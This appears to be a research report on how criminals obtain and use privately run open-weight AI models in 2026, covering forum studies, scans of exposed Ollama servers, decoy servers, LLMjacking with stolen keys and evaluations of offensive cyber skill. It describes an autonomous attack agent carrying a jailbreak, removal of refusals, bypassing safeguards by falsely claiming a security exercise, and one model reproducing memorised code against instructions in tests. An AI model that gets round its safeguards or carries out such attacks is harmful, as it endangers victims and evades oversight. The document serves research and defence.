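Flashpoint, a company that sells information gathered from criminal forums and chats, believes this move is already well under way. Its report *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cybersecurity Threats*, which covers January to June 2026, describes packaged AI tools trained for crime as widely available for private use. According to the company, attackers increasingly run such tools on their own machines, so they no longer need to talk to developers or buy access on public forums.

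If this is right, forums could get quieter as attackers use AI more. But Flashpoint doesn't say how many private installations there are or name any of the tools or models. It also doesn't explain how it observed activity that, by its own account, mostly happens in closed environments. Its analysts may have read posts by people who described their setups, or they may have inferred the change from a fall in requests for help.

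Flashpoint's own figures don't suggest that forums are getting quieter. It counted over 22 million posts about AI and crime in the six months. Enterprise Security Tech reported an earlier Flashpoint count of over 2.5 million between January and May 2025. If the counts are comparable, the monthly average rose from about 0.5 million to 3.7 million. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* then described rapid growth in AI-related discussion in October 2026.

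The Cambridge sample also grew quickly, gaining about 77,000 threads when the researchers extended it by seven months. That is roughly 11,000 threads a month, compared with 2,600 a month before. Some of the growth may come from changes in the collection.

An overall rise in posts is consistent with Flashpoint's claim, because skilled attackers could be posting less while beginners and sellers post more. Advertisements and spam also inflate the total. In an August press release, Flashpoint (2026) called the 22 million posts "discussions", but the figure in the report includes posts "discussing or advertising" AI for crime.

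Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that in April 2026 a forum member recommended Metatron, a free security-testing assistant that runs entirely on the user's computer. This supports Flashpoint's claim that packaged private tools are available, although Metatron is a legitimate program and the member was spreading it through a forum. Sophos has also seen more offers since January to hire AI specialists or work with them, which is evidence against the idea that attackers no longer need outside help. However, Sophos gives no totals and hasn't checked the capabilities that sellers advertise.

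### Weighing the two accounts

The first version of the Cambridge paper covered the period up to the end of 2025, just before Flashpoint's period began, so both findings could have been correct for different times. The revised version mostly rules out that explanation.

The two also mean different things by adoption. Flashpoint's main evidence is about the availability of AI tools, while Hughes and colleagues looked for signs that people were using AI successfully and that it had changed the business of crime. Private tools could be easy to get, and some attackers could use them every day, without the business of crime changing.

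Flashpoint claims that unsophisticated attackers can now produce malware components instantly, but the Cambridge study by Hughes and colleagues found beginners still struggling in 2026. Their study is more convincing on this point because they explain how they chose their threads and where their methods failed, and other academics can get the data under a license. Outsiders can't check Flashpoint's claim this way, and Flashpoint benefits commercially if customers believe in a growing threat that they can't see without its help.

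The Cambridge study is much less useful for judging how many people use AI privately. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people may find good uses for AI without discussing them. But they argue that a method that worked would normally lead to guides, tools and support for sale, as earlier criminal methods did. Sellers would want to advertise, and forum members could gain status by showing off the method.

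That argument works well for tools made specially for crime, but less well for open-weight models, because hobbyists and companies already publish free software and instructions for running them. In a similar case from the study, some forum members asked for bots that browse websites like humans, but no market developed because mainstream companies' agents could already do much of this. The lack of a criminal market can therefore mean that the ordinary product is good enough.

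A fall in discussion is also hard to interpret. Posts about automatically written articles declined steadily after an early peak, and Hughes and colleagues think this may show that the methods had matured and people no longer needed to discuss them. Posts about criminal chatbots also declined, but they saw little sign that the chatbots had succeeded. Earlier posts support the distinction, because members had shared working methods for articles but complained about the chatbots. Someone who sets up a private model without ever asking for help leaves no such posts, so a lack of forum posts is weak evidence that private use is rare, for much the same reason that a lack of provider records is.

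Researchers could use existing data in CrimeBB to count monthly mentions of open-weight models, programs such as Ollama, and the graphics cards people buy to run the models. They could also track requests for help, such as one from a Dread user who in May 2025 offered $120 an hour for help finding and setting up a model for illegal questions that wasn't only available on a website. If Flashpoint is right, such requests should have become rarer in 2026 while signs of private use increased.

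Researchers would learn even more by following individual accounts. A member who has moved to a private model might stop asking for jailbreaks and stolen keys but keep selling malware or stolen data, while one who has given up on AI might return to ready-made scripts. If a member leaves the forum, researchers can't tell from the posts which of these happened.

Hughes and colleagues recommend interviewing forum members, which could reach some people who use AI without posting about it. Seized computers would be better evidence of which models people run. Police usually arrest people for reasons unrelated to their choice of model, so a count of the models on seized computers would be less biased toward users of hosted services than provider records are. It would still miss criminals who avoid arrest.

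## Internet scans and decoy servers

If a computer running an open-weight model accepts connections from the internet, researchers can find it with a scan, even if the person running the model never mentions it on a forum. In a scan, a program sends a short request to many addresses and notes which ones answer like a model server. Researchers can also set up a decoy server, often called a honeypot, which looks like an unprotected model. The decoy attracts people looking for somebody else's model to use, and it records whatever they send.

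### Open Ollama servers

Much of this work concerns servers that run models through Ollama. By default, it accepts requests only from the same computer. An owner can open it to the network by changing one setting, and Ollama doesn't ask visitors for a password. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, warns that owners can also open it by accident. Many people install Ollama through Docker, a system for packaging software, and the sample command in Ollama's instructions makes the model reachable from outside. Docker also bypasses a common Linux firewall, so an owner may wrongly believe that the server is protected.

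For *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, the security company SentinelOne worked with Censys, which scans the internet to map it. They looked for open Ollama servers for 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once. About 23,000 appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of all sightings. Home internet connections often change their address, so the total of 175,108 may count some machines several times.

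Cornelißen reports a much lower count from a single day, November 10, 2026, when Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers. A one-day count leaves out machines that come and go, and the companies may have different criteria for an open server, so the lower number doesn't mean that owners had closed most of them since January. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports that exposures of AI tools as a whole grew by that much in nine months.

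The scans also differ on where the hosts are. About 30% of the hosts in the SentinelOne and Censys scan were in China and 20% in the United States, according to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax. In Rapid7's scan, Germany had the largest share at 17%, ahead of China at 15% and the United States at 14%. A host's address seldom identifies its owner. SentinelOne could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method.

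Meta's Llama models were the most common, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, however the researchers counted. Most models were in compressed four-bit formats, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. Models of that size fit easily on a gaming graphics card and are far weaker than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. The scan is therefore better evidence of what hobbyists and small companies run than of what a well-funded attacker would choose.

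### Signs of misuse on open servers

Some Ollama servers reveal a model's system prompt along with its name. SentinelOne and Censys could read the prompts for about a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm. That is about 2% of all the models observed, but the researchers couldn't judge the three quarters with hidden prompts. The 7.5% figure comes from the Reuters story and isn't in SentinelOne's own write-up. It covers more than hacking, because the researchers' list of harms includes harassment, violent content, fraud and child sexual abuse material. It also doesn't show whether anyone used the models to cause harm.

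Reuters reported hundreds of cases in which somebody had explicitly removed a model's guardrails. SentinelOne gave a more exact figure of at least 201 hosts with standard "uncensored" prompts, which tell a model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could count only visible prompts and an abliterated model doesn't need one. But the survey of Hugging Face found that many people want an uncensored model for role-play, so the owners of these hosts aren't necessarily criminals.

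Nearly half the hosts offered a model that supports tool calling. SentinelOne considers this the most serious risk, because a stranger could use the model to operate the owner's software. This is possible only if the owner has connected software to the model, which the scan does not show. Even if the owner has connected none, an attacker could use the model with their own tools.

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that people were clearly using this spare capacity, and that some of the uses were "obviously criminal". The scan alone can't establish this, because it recorded the servers' settings and not the prompts visitors sent.

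Rapid7 found better evidence that outsiders had accessed the servers. On 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (55%), the list of models contained entries that outsiders had probably added. Many had names such as "beacon" or included the server's own address, which suggests somebody was checking which servers would carry out commands. Some of these entries dated from June and were still there in November. On 55 servers, entries contained encoded paths to files that hold passwords or other secrets, though Rapid7 couldn't tell whether the outsiders had obtained the files.

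Other entries had names like "gpt-4o" and "claude-3-opus", which Ollama can't run. Rapid7 thinks they are small models under false names. Someone may have renamed them to resell them as the real models, or to make them work with software that requests a commercial model by name.

Even when attackers clearly break into a server, they may not use its AI model. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* (2026) describes a campaign that mostly hit servers with AI software such as Ollama. The attackers wanted the machines mainly to mine cryptocurrency.

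### What decoys attract

A decoy model server can capture an attacker's plans. Model servers don't normally remember earlier requests, so an attack tool has to send its instructions and the results so far each time it requests a decision. If it sends them to a decoy, the researchers receive them all.

Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a researcher's decoy server that appeared on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, within three hours. An hour later, somebody was testing what it could do. The decoy received more than 113,000 requests in the following month, but only 23% were attempts to find or exploit AI. The rest were presumably the routine probes that any server on the internet receives, so the total number of requests to a decoy is a poor measure of interest in AI.

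Most of the AI-related requests are attempts to find out which models are available. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* reports tens of thousands of requests between February and June 2026 that checked whether a server was running and which models it had. Another common method is to ask how many states there are in the United States, which seems harmless, but the way a model answers helps identify it. Didier Stevens, who handles incidents for the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, says in IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) that the people asking want to use the models, not necessarily break into them. Bob Rudis of the security company GreyNoise thinks a list of open models would be valuable to brokers who sell access.

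Some visitors to decoy servers aren't criminals. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that GreyNoise recorded 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026 and suspected that some came from "grey-hat" operators, who probe systems without permission but may not intend any crime. Other visitors may not know where their requests are going. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarizes a case in which somebody found a decoy and added it to a service that offered "free" models. The decoy then received a programmer's genuine session, including the contents of the programmer's folders, so counting every visitor as an attacker would wrongly include that person.

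### The agent that Symantec caught

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a decoy server that logged more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* reports that most of these were reconnaissance, attempts to use stolen API keys, and searches for configuration files left open by mistake. One request came from an AI attack agent whose operators had mistaken the decoy for a working model and sent it the agent's full instructions.

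The agent was meant to search the internet for vulnerable systems, break into them through flaws in common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It had about 74 tools, including some for controlling a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The operators allowed it up to 100,000 steps without human approval. They also included a jailbreak in case the stolen model was a commercial one with safeguards. Some tools looked for more leaked keys and open model servers, which could supply the computing power for further break-ins.

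A day later, the decoy received a request from a different address to decode a script that installed mining software and seemed to be written for camera servers. Symantec did not run the script or the agent's tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that none of the techniques is new but that combining them lowers the skill needed for a broad campaign.

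That may be right, but the decoy could only show what the operators wanted the agent to do, not whether it would have worked. A model running on a gaming graphics card would probably lose track of its task long before 100,000 steps. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* says the agent stole data and installed miners, but also notes that Symantec doesn't say how many victims or attackers there were.

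Two other companies saw similar tools. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an operator whom Sysdig watched in June 2026. The operator used an open Ollama server for about eight and a half hours to run a program that identifies a target's software, looks up its known flaws and writes attacks on them. The program requested seven models by name, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an abliterated version of Llama. Ollama doesn't offer the commercial models, so the operator had apparently taken a tool that also works with paid services and pointed it at a free server. During the session, the operator kept adding stages to the program and rewriting others.

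All the targets were on private practice networks, and Clark says it is unclear whether the operator meant to use the tool for crime. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes an operator who checked which models a decoy had, then sent it a set of tools for breaking into websites and cloud systems but did not give it a target. Both operators used computing power without permission, but neither case shows an attack on a real victim.

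### LLMjacking and who sees what

At first, LLMjacking depended on stolen cloud credentials. When Sysdig named the practice in May 2024, it estimated that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day. By 2025, according to Clark, resellers were passing customers' requests through stolen accounts on a large scale. The spread of self-hosted models then gave attackers a second source of model access that doesn't require stealing a key.

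An attacker with a stolen key first has to find out whether it works. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) is based partly on break-ins that Mandiant investigated. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) explains that one group in the report took keys from public code on GitHub and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alarms. In several other cases, the attackers switched on AI services that the victim had switched off, so a company can become a victim without using AI at all.

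Google calls the services that resell stolen access "LLM Mixers". One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google believes Jet Night can profit at that price only by using stolen keys. One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. The calls averaged almost $2 each, so they were probably long requests like those coding agents send.

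Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case that the security company CrowdStrike investigated in May 2026. Nearly 200,000 requests went through one victim's account in two minutes, and many seemed to come from a reseller's customers.

As with any stolen key, the provider sees requests from the victim's account, and the victim sees only a bill. The reseller knows its customers only by their payments and usernames, and has no reason to share that information. If a customer uses Claude to write malware, Anthropic might flag the prompt and block the account. This would stop the victim's legitimate work, but interrupt the customer only until the reseller switched to another key. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims had discovered the theft and revoked their keys.

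The number of suspicious accounts is a poor guide to the number of attackers, because hundreds of people can use one stolen account and one person's requests can be spread over dozens of accounts. Many of the users may be programmers who want a cheap subscription.

Usually, no AI provider can see how a hijacked Ollama server is being used. However, 79% of the open servers in Rapid7's scan listed a model that runs in Ollama's own cloud. If the owner had signed in, a stranger could use that model through the owner's account, and Ollama would receive the requests. Rapid7 sent no prompts to test this, so it doesn't know how many owners had signed in.

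### What careless operators show about careful ones

An attacker can avoid both scans and decoys without any special skill. Ollama is private by default, so an attacker who installs it on their own computer and keeps that setting will never appear in a scan. They also don't need to use a stranger's server, and anyone planning a serious attack has good reason not to, because the owner might be recording every prompt. Google has already seen a suspected Chinese group install open-weight models inside hacked cloud systems, which SiliconANGLE says kept its prompts away from commercial providers' monitoring.

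The two methods also sample different people. The owners of open servers are mostly careless hobbyists and companies, and few of them are likely to be attackers. Decoys may well catch attackers, but only those willing to trust an unfamiliar server. Neither group is a representative sample of attackers who run models privately.

Careless operators aren't always unskilled, though. The people behind BOSSAI and the exploit_agent system that Google found built elaborate operations but left a server open. The tools careless operators use are therefore a reasonable guide to what careful ones could use, especially since many are free. If somebody can connect a stolen model to 74 attack tools, a more careful person can do the same with a better model on a rented machine.

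The scan found 201 hosts with "uncensored" prompts, but it can't show how many such servers exist in total because it doesn't measure how often owners leave them open. The total would be about 2,000 if one owner in ten does so, and about 200,000 if one in a thousand does. Criminals probably leave their servers open less often than hobbyists do. If the number of open servers grows, more people may be running models, or a larger share of them may be leaving their servers open.

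Researchers could narrow the range by starting with attackers found in some other way, such as through a victim's investigation or a police seizure, and checking how many of their model servers had ever appeared in Censys' records. If 5 in 100 had, each exposed server would represent about 20 servers run by attackers. That estimate would probably still be too low, because attackers whom police and victims identify are likely to be less careful than those who get away.

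## Tests of the offensive skill of open-weight models

Researchers can download the same open-weight models that attackers run in private, so they can measure what the models can do, even though nobody can count how many attackers are running. In 2026, two government institutes, several companies and a research group had open-weight models attack practice targets and compared the results with those of hosted models. High scores are evidence that attackers can get capable models, but not that they use them or cause harm with them.

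### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first comparison of open-weight and hosted models. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was possibly the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released.

Part of the comparison used 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, such as exploiting a software flaw, working out what a compiled program does or breaking weak encryption. The institute sorts them by the experience a person would typically need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

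GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. This held at each of the four difficulty levels, although the hardest had only eight tasks, too few for a precise comparison. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also ran the models on simulated networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

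GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the leading models for cyber tasks. The institute's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on long attacks.

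In the institute's unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, open-weight models lagged hosted ones by 6 to 10 months. The lag has probably shrunk, but the institute warns that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match hosted models' large jump in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By July, newer hosted models were already far ahead on the simulated network. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

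At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, roughly half that with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Low prices make a weaker model more useful to an attacker, who could attack about 70 networks with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of attacking one with Opus 4.5. If many of the targets have poor security, a tool that usually fails may still pay for itself. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but the institute got past this by asking again a few times.

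The simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-run company's. They have no defensive software and nobody watching for intruders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. However, the institute made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, which an attacker with a few months might do. It thinks this made its results slightly too low. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't follow a long plan. If planning is the problem, general progress in AI agents could make open-weight models better attackers, even if nobody trains them to hack.

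### What open-weight models could do by July 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, though it used different tests. CAISI combines its test results with a method based on item response theory, which exam designers use. It estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks, so it can place models on one scale even if they were given somewhat different tests. On this scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance.

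One of the pooled tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 38.1% and Mythos Preview earned 57.2%. CAISI had switched off the hosted models' outer safeguards for this test, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than CAISI did.

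GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests that CAISI tried. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve similar work without a stated malicious purpose.

The security company Irregular found a clearer weakness in GLM-5.2, which didn't complete any of the company's multi-stage attacks. The model often finished scouting the target, or even an early break-in, but couldn't carry the attack through the remaining steps. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular's paper, still places it in the same range as Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

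The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by the two government institutes of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody gives it a way in and tells it to attack.

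But Kimi K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best hosted models did so on an average of 20. In these tests, as of July 2026, open-weight models could sometimes move through a badly protected network, but none had built a complete attack on a browser's code.

### GLM-5.3

Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. The company had trained the model specifically to find software flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. By Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the models Zhipu tested on ExploitBench, only those two scored higher.

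CAISI was more cautious on September 17. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far but estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published their own tests twelve days later. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%) and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (about 14%). These rates are much lower than the scores in CAISI's tests because they don't count partial progress. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance. If both had the same true success rate, a gap of six or more successes would appear more than half the time.

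In Anthropic's second test, which it designed itself, models had to take control of programs from open-source projects. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks and Mythos Preview on 6. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none, and Tom's Hardware reports the same for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GLM-5.3 had only four successes, but they are unlikely to be luck because four other models had none.

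Anthropic also had researchers work with the model. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws into a working attack on Chrome. According to Kumari, this cost $20.40 and took the model eight hours and a person 20 minutes. These cases show what a skilled person can do with the model, but the 410 attempts are better evidence of its ability without skilled help.

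Anthropic could benefit if customers and governments came to see a cheap open-weight model as dangerous, because it competed with Zhipu, was preparing to go public and had called for regulation. But CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be a strong attacker before Anthropic published, and Irregular reached the same conclusion in October. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once and refused none of them. No open-weight model had done better in Irregular's tests, and GLM-5.2 had completed none. GLM-5.3 was still well behind the best hosted models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

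The claim that GLM-5.3 nearly equals Mythos Preview depends more on Anthropic's own tests. CAISI's estimate gives it some support, because Mythos Preview came out in April, four to five months before GLM-5.3's weights.

Irregular's results also show that tests built on well-known software can exaggerate how good any model is at finding new flaws. In a separate test, the company planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what the testers changed, which an attacker looking for a real flaw can't do. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Irregular had also seen hosted models use remembered code, so the problem doesn't necessarily make GLM-5.3 look better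 than its competitors.

### The cost of removing refusals

Fasano and colleagues also made a version of GLM-5.3 that seldom refuses. Making it took about 2,200 hours of GPU time and cost roughly $4,400, according to the Japanese trade press article *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* (ITmedia). The altered model refused about 3%, 2% and 12% of requests on three standard sets of harmful requests. It did as well as the original on science tests and scored only a few percent lower on some of the cyber tests.

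Tracebit's small test had suggested that abliteration makes a model a worse attacker. Anthropic's result doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because Tracebit tested a much smaller model and the quality of such alterations varies. Anthropic's result shows that a well-funded attacker could avoid most of this loss of skill. Only one person has to alter the model, because anyone can then copy the file, and hobbyists already share thousands of such models for free.

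ITmedia also cautions against misreading Anthropic's finding that attackers could bypass the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The safeguards failed 64% of the time when someone falsely told the original model that they were running a security exercise, and 100% of the time in the altered model. An attacker who uses GLM-5.3 through someone else's service can't alter it, so the 64% figure is more relevant to them, though they could also try other tricks.

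### Six versions of Firefox

The most realistic public test of GLM-5.3 used a real browser, Firefox. Its maker, Mozilla, publishes the browser's source code, including security fixes that haven't yet reached users. Anybody who reads a fix can try to work out the flaw it repairs and attack people who are still waiting for the update. Security specialists call the time between a fix's publication and its delivery to users the patch gap.

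*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 exploit the patch gap. They wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. For each version of Firefox, it had up to 48 hours and could use only information that was public when that version came out.

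GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six browser versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The model diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that didn't work and combined several flaws when one wasn't enough to get past the browser's protections. Its training data can't have included the fixes, because its weights came out before Mozilla published the fixes.

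The $1,000 figure leaves out most of the project's cost. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker would also have to build something to test attacks on, though they could spread the cost over many attacks.

The six successes also aren't independent. Each attack on the most recent versions combined a flaw from a recent fix with the same unpublished flaw, which was used to get past Firefox's protections. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it on October 27. Later attacks should be harder as a result, and a test on six newer versions might have a lower success rate.

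Similar attacks on Chrome failed, even though Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on them as well. Anthropic's 50 successes on ExploitBench were against V8, only one part of Chrome, and they began with a flaw the testers had chosen. An attack on the whole browser also has to get through its other defenses. Ament and colleagues don't consider the failure strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since the attacks might succeed with better instructions or a stronger model.

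Epoch AI ran GLM-5.3 through hosting companies, including Zhipu, rather than on its own hardware, and told the model that the work was a security exercise. None of the companies' safeguards interrupted the work, although Ament and colleagues say it was otherwise indistinguishable from a real attack. The hosts received every request, but apparently none recognized a possible attack. An attacker may therefore be able to use a strong open-weight model on a shared service for months without paying for a private machine.

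### Why the estimates of the lag differ

CAISI puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind hosted models, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, puts it six to seven months behind. These are the main estimates for cyber skills in 2026, with the lag for Mythos Preview worked out from the release dates:

| Tester | Open-weight model | Type of test | Estimated lag |
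|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several tests, pooled | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | September assessment | About 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Building attacks on known flaws | 4 to 5 months behind Mythos Preview |
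| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index of cyber skill | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the difference may be due to the date from which the lag is counted. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the example of Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On a general index, it was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because no better open-weight model had appeared in between.

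CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 about three weeks after its weights came out. Epoch AI published its estimate in October. According to the summary by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the top hosted models of "6-7 months ago". If Epoch AI counted back from about the date of that newsletter, October 23, it was comparing GLM-5.3 with models from late March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared, and the two estimates nearly agree. If it counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the comparison was with models from January or February, and the estimates disagree.

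The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. GLM-5.2's lag was four months on the UK institute's short tasks and almost seven on its simulated networks, so two careful testers' estimates could differ by almost three months just because one gives more weight to long attacks.

Hosted models also improve in jumps, so a small difference in scores can mean a large difference in the estimated lag. Suppose that GLM-5.3 scores just above Mythos Preview on one index and just below it on another. The first index would match it with a model from April. The second might match it with the weaker models of February, which would add about two months to the lag, even if both indexes were accurate. A lag of "four to seven months" is therefore a better summary than any single figure in the table.

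Open-weight models may lag further behind hosted models in cyber skills than in general ability. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated the general lag at 4.4 months in September, and that Epoch AI estimated it at about four months. A longer lag in cyber skills could come from security work by companies that host their models, but it could also come from the choice of tests.

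All these figures are for the best open-weight models, which few people have the hardware to run. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best one that runs on a single GPU scored 23 points below. An attacker limited to one gaming GPU is therefore further behind than any estimate in the table.

### Models released after GLM-5.3

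Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers before it published the weights in November. The company removed data about hacking from the model's training but kept data about general programming, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot said it didn't want an open-weight release to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks.

On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The restricted version failed twice as often but still did better than Kimi K3. Based on Moonshot's early figures, Ament and colleagues thought it might even be stronger than GLM-5.3 at the kind of work they tested.

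Leaving knowledge out of a model is probably harder to reverse than training it to refuse, because an attacker would need data and expertise to teach the model what it lacks. But exploiting software depends heavily on understanding code, and Moonshot can't remove that understanding without ruining the product.

Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1, is the strongest American open-weight model in Raschka's general comparison. At release, it was 175 days behind the hosted models and about three months behind the leading Chinese open-weight model. These general scores don't show how well Ergo can hack.

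### The lag as a window

The UK institute describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best hosted models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Anthropic used the lag this way when it gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

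The lag also gives AI companies time to observe how an ability is used. While only hosted models have the ability, anyone who uses AI for it, even with stolen keys, has to send requests to one of the companies that run those models. The companies may still fail to recognize an attack, but the evidence is in their records. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, some attackers can use it where no AI company keeps a record, and nobody knows how much of this use there is.

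For complete attacks on a browser's code, the window lasted from April to the end of August 2026, if Anthropic's tests are a fair guide. Suppose the companies whose models could build such attacks had searched their records from those months and found nobody building them. If their detection was good, this would have been strong evidence that hardly anyone was doing so with AI. The same result for October would be much weaker evidence, because an attacker could have used GLM-5.3 instead. Tests of skill can't show whether anyone did.

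Open-weight models caught up sooner with the hosted models used for simpler attacks. The hacker in the OALABS Research case did most of his work with Claude Opus 4.5, and by June 2026 GLM-5.2 could get about as far as Opus 4.5 on the simulated network. This gives some support to Uren's argument that the same hacker could now work without hosted models, though GLM-5.2 needs a much larger machine than the model Uren had in mind.

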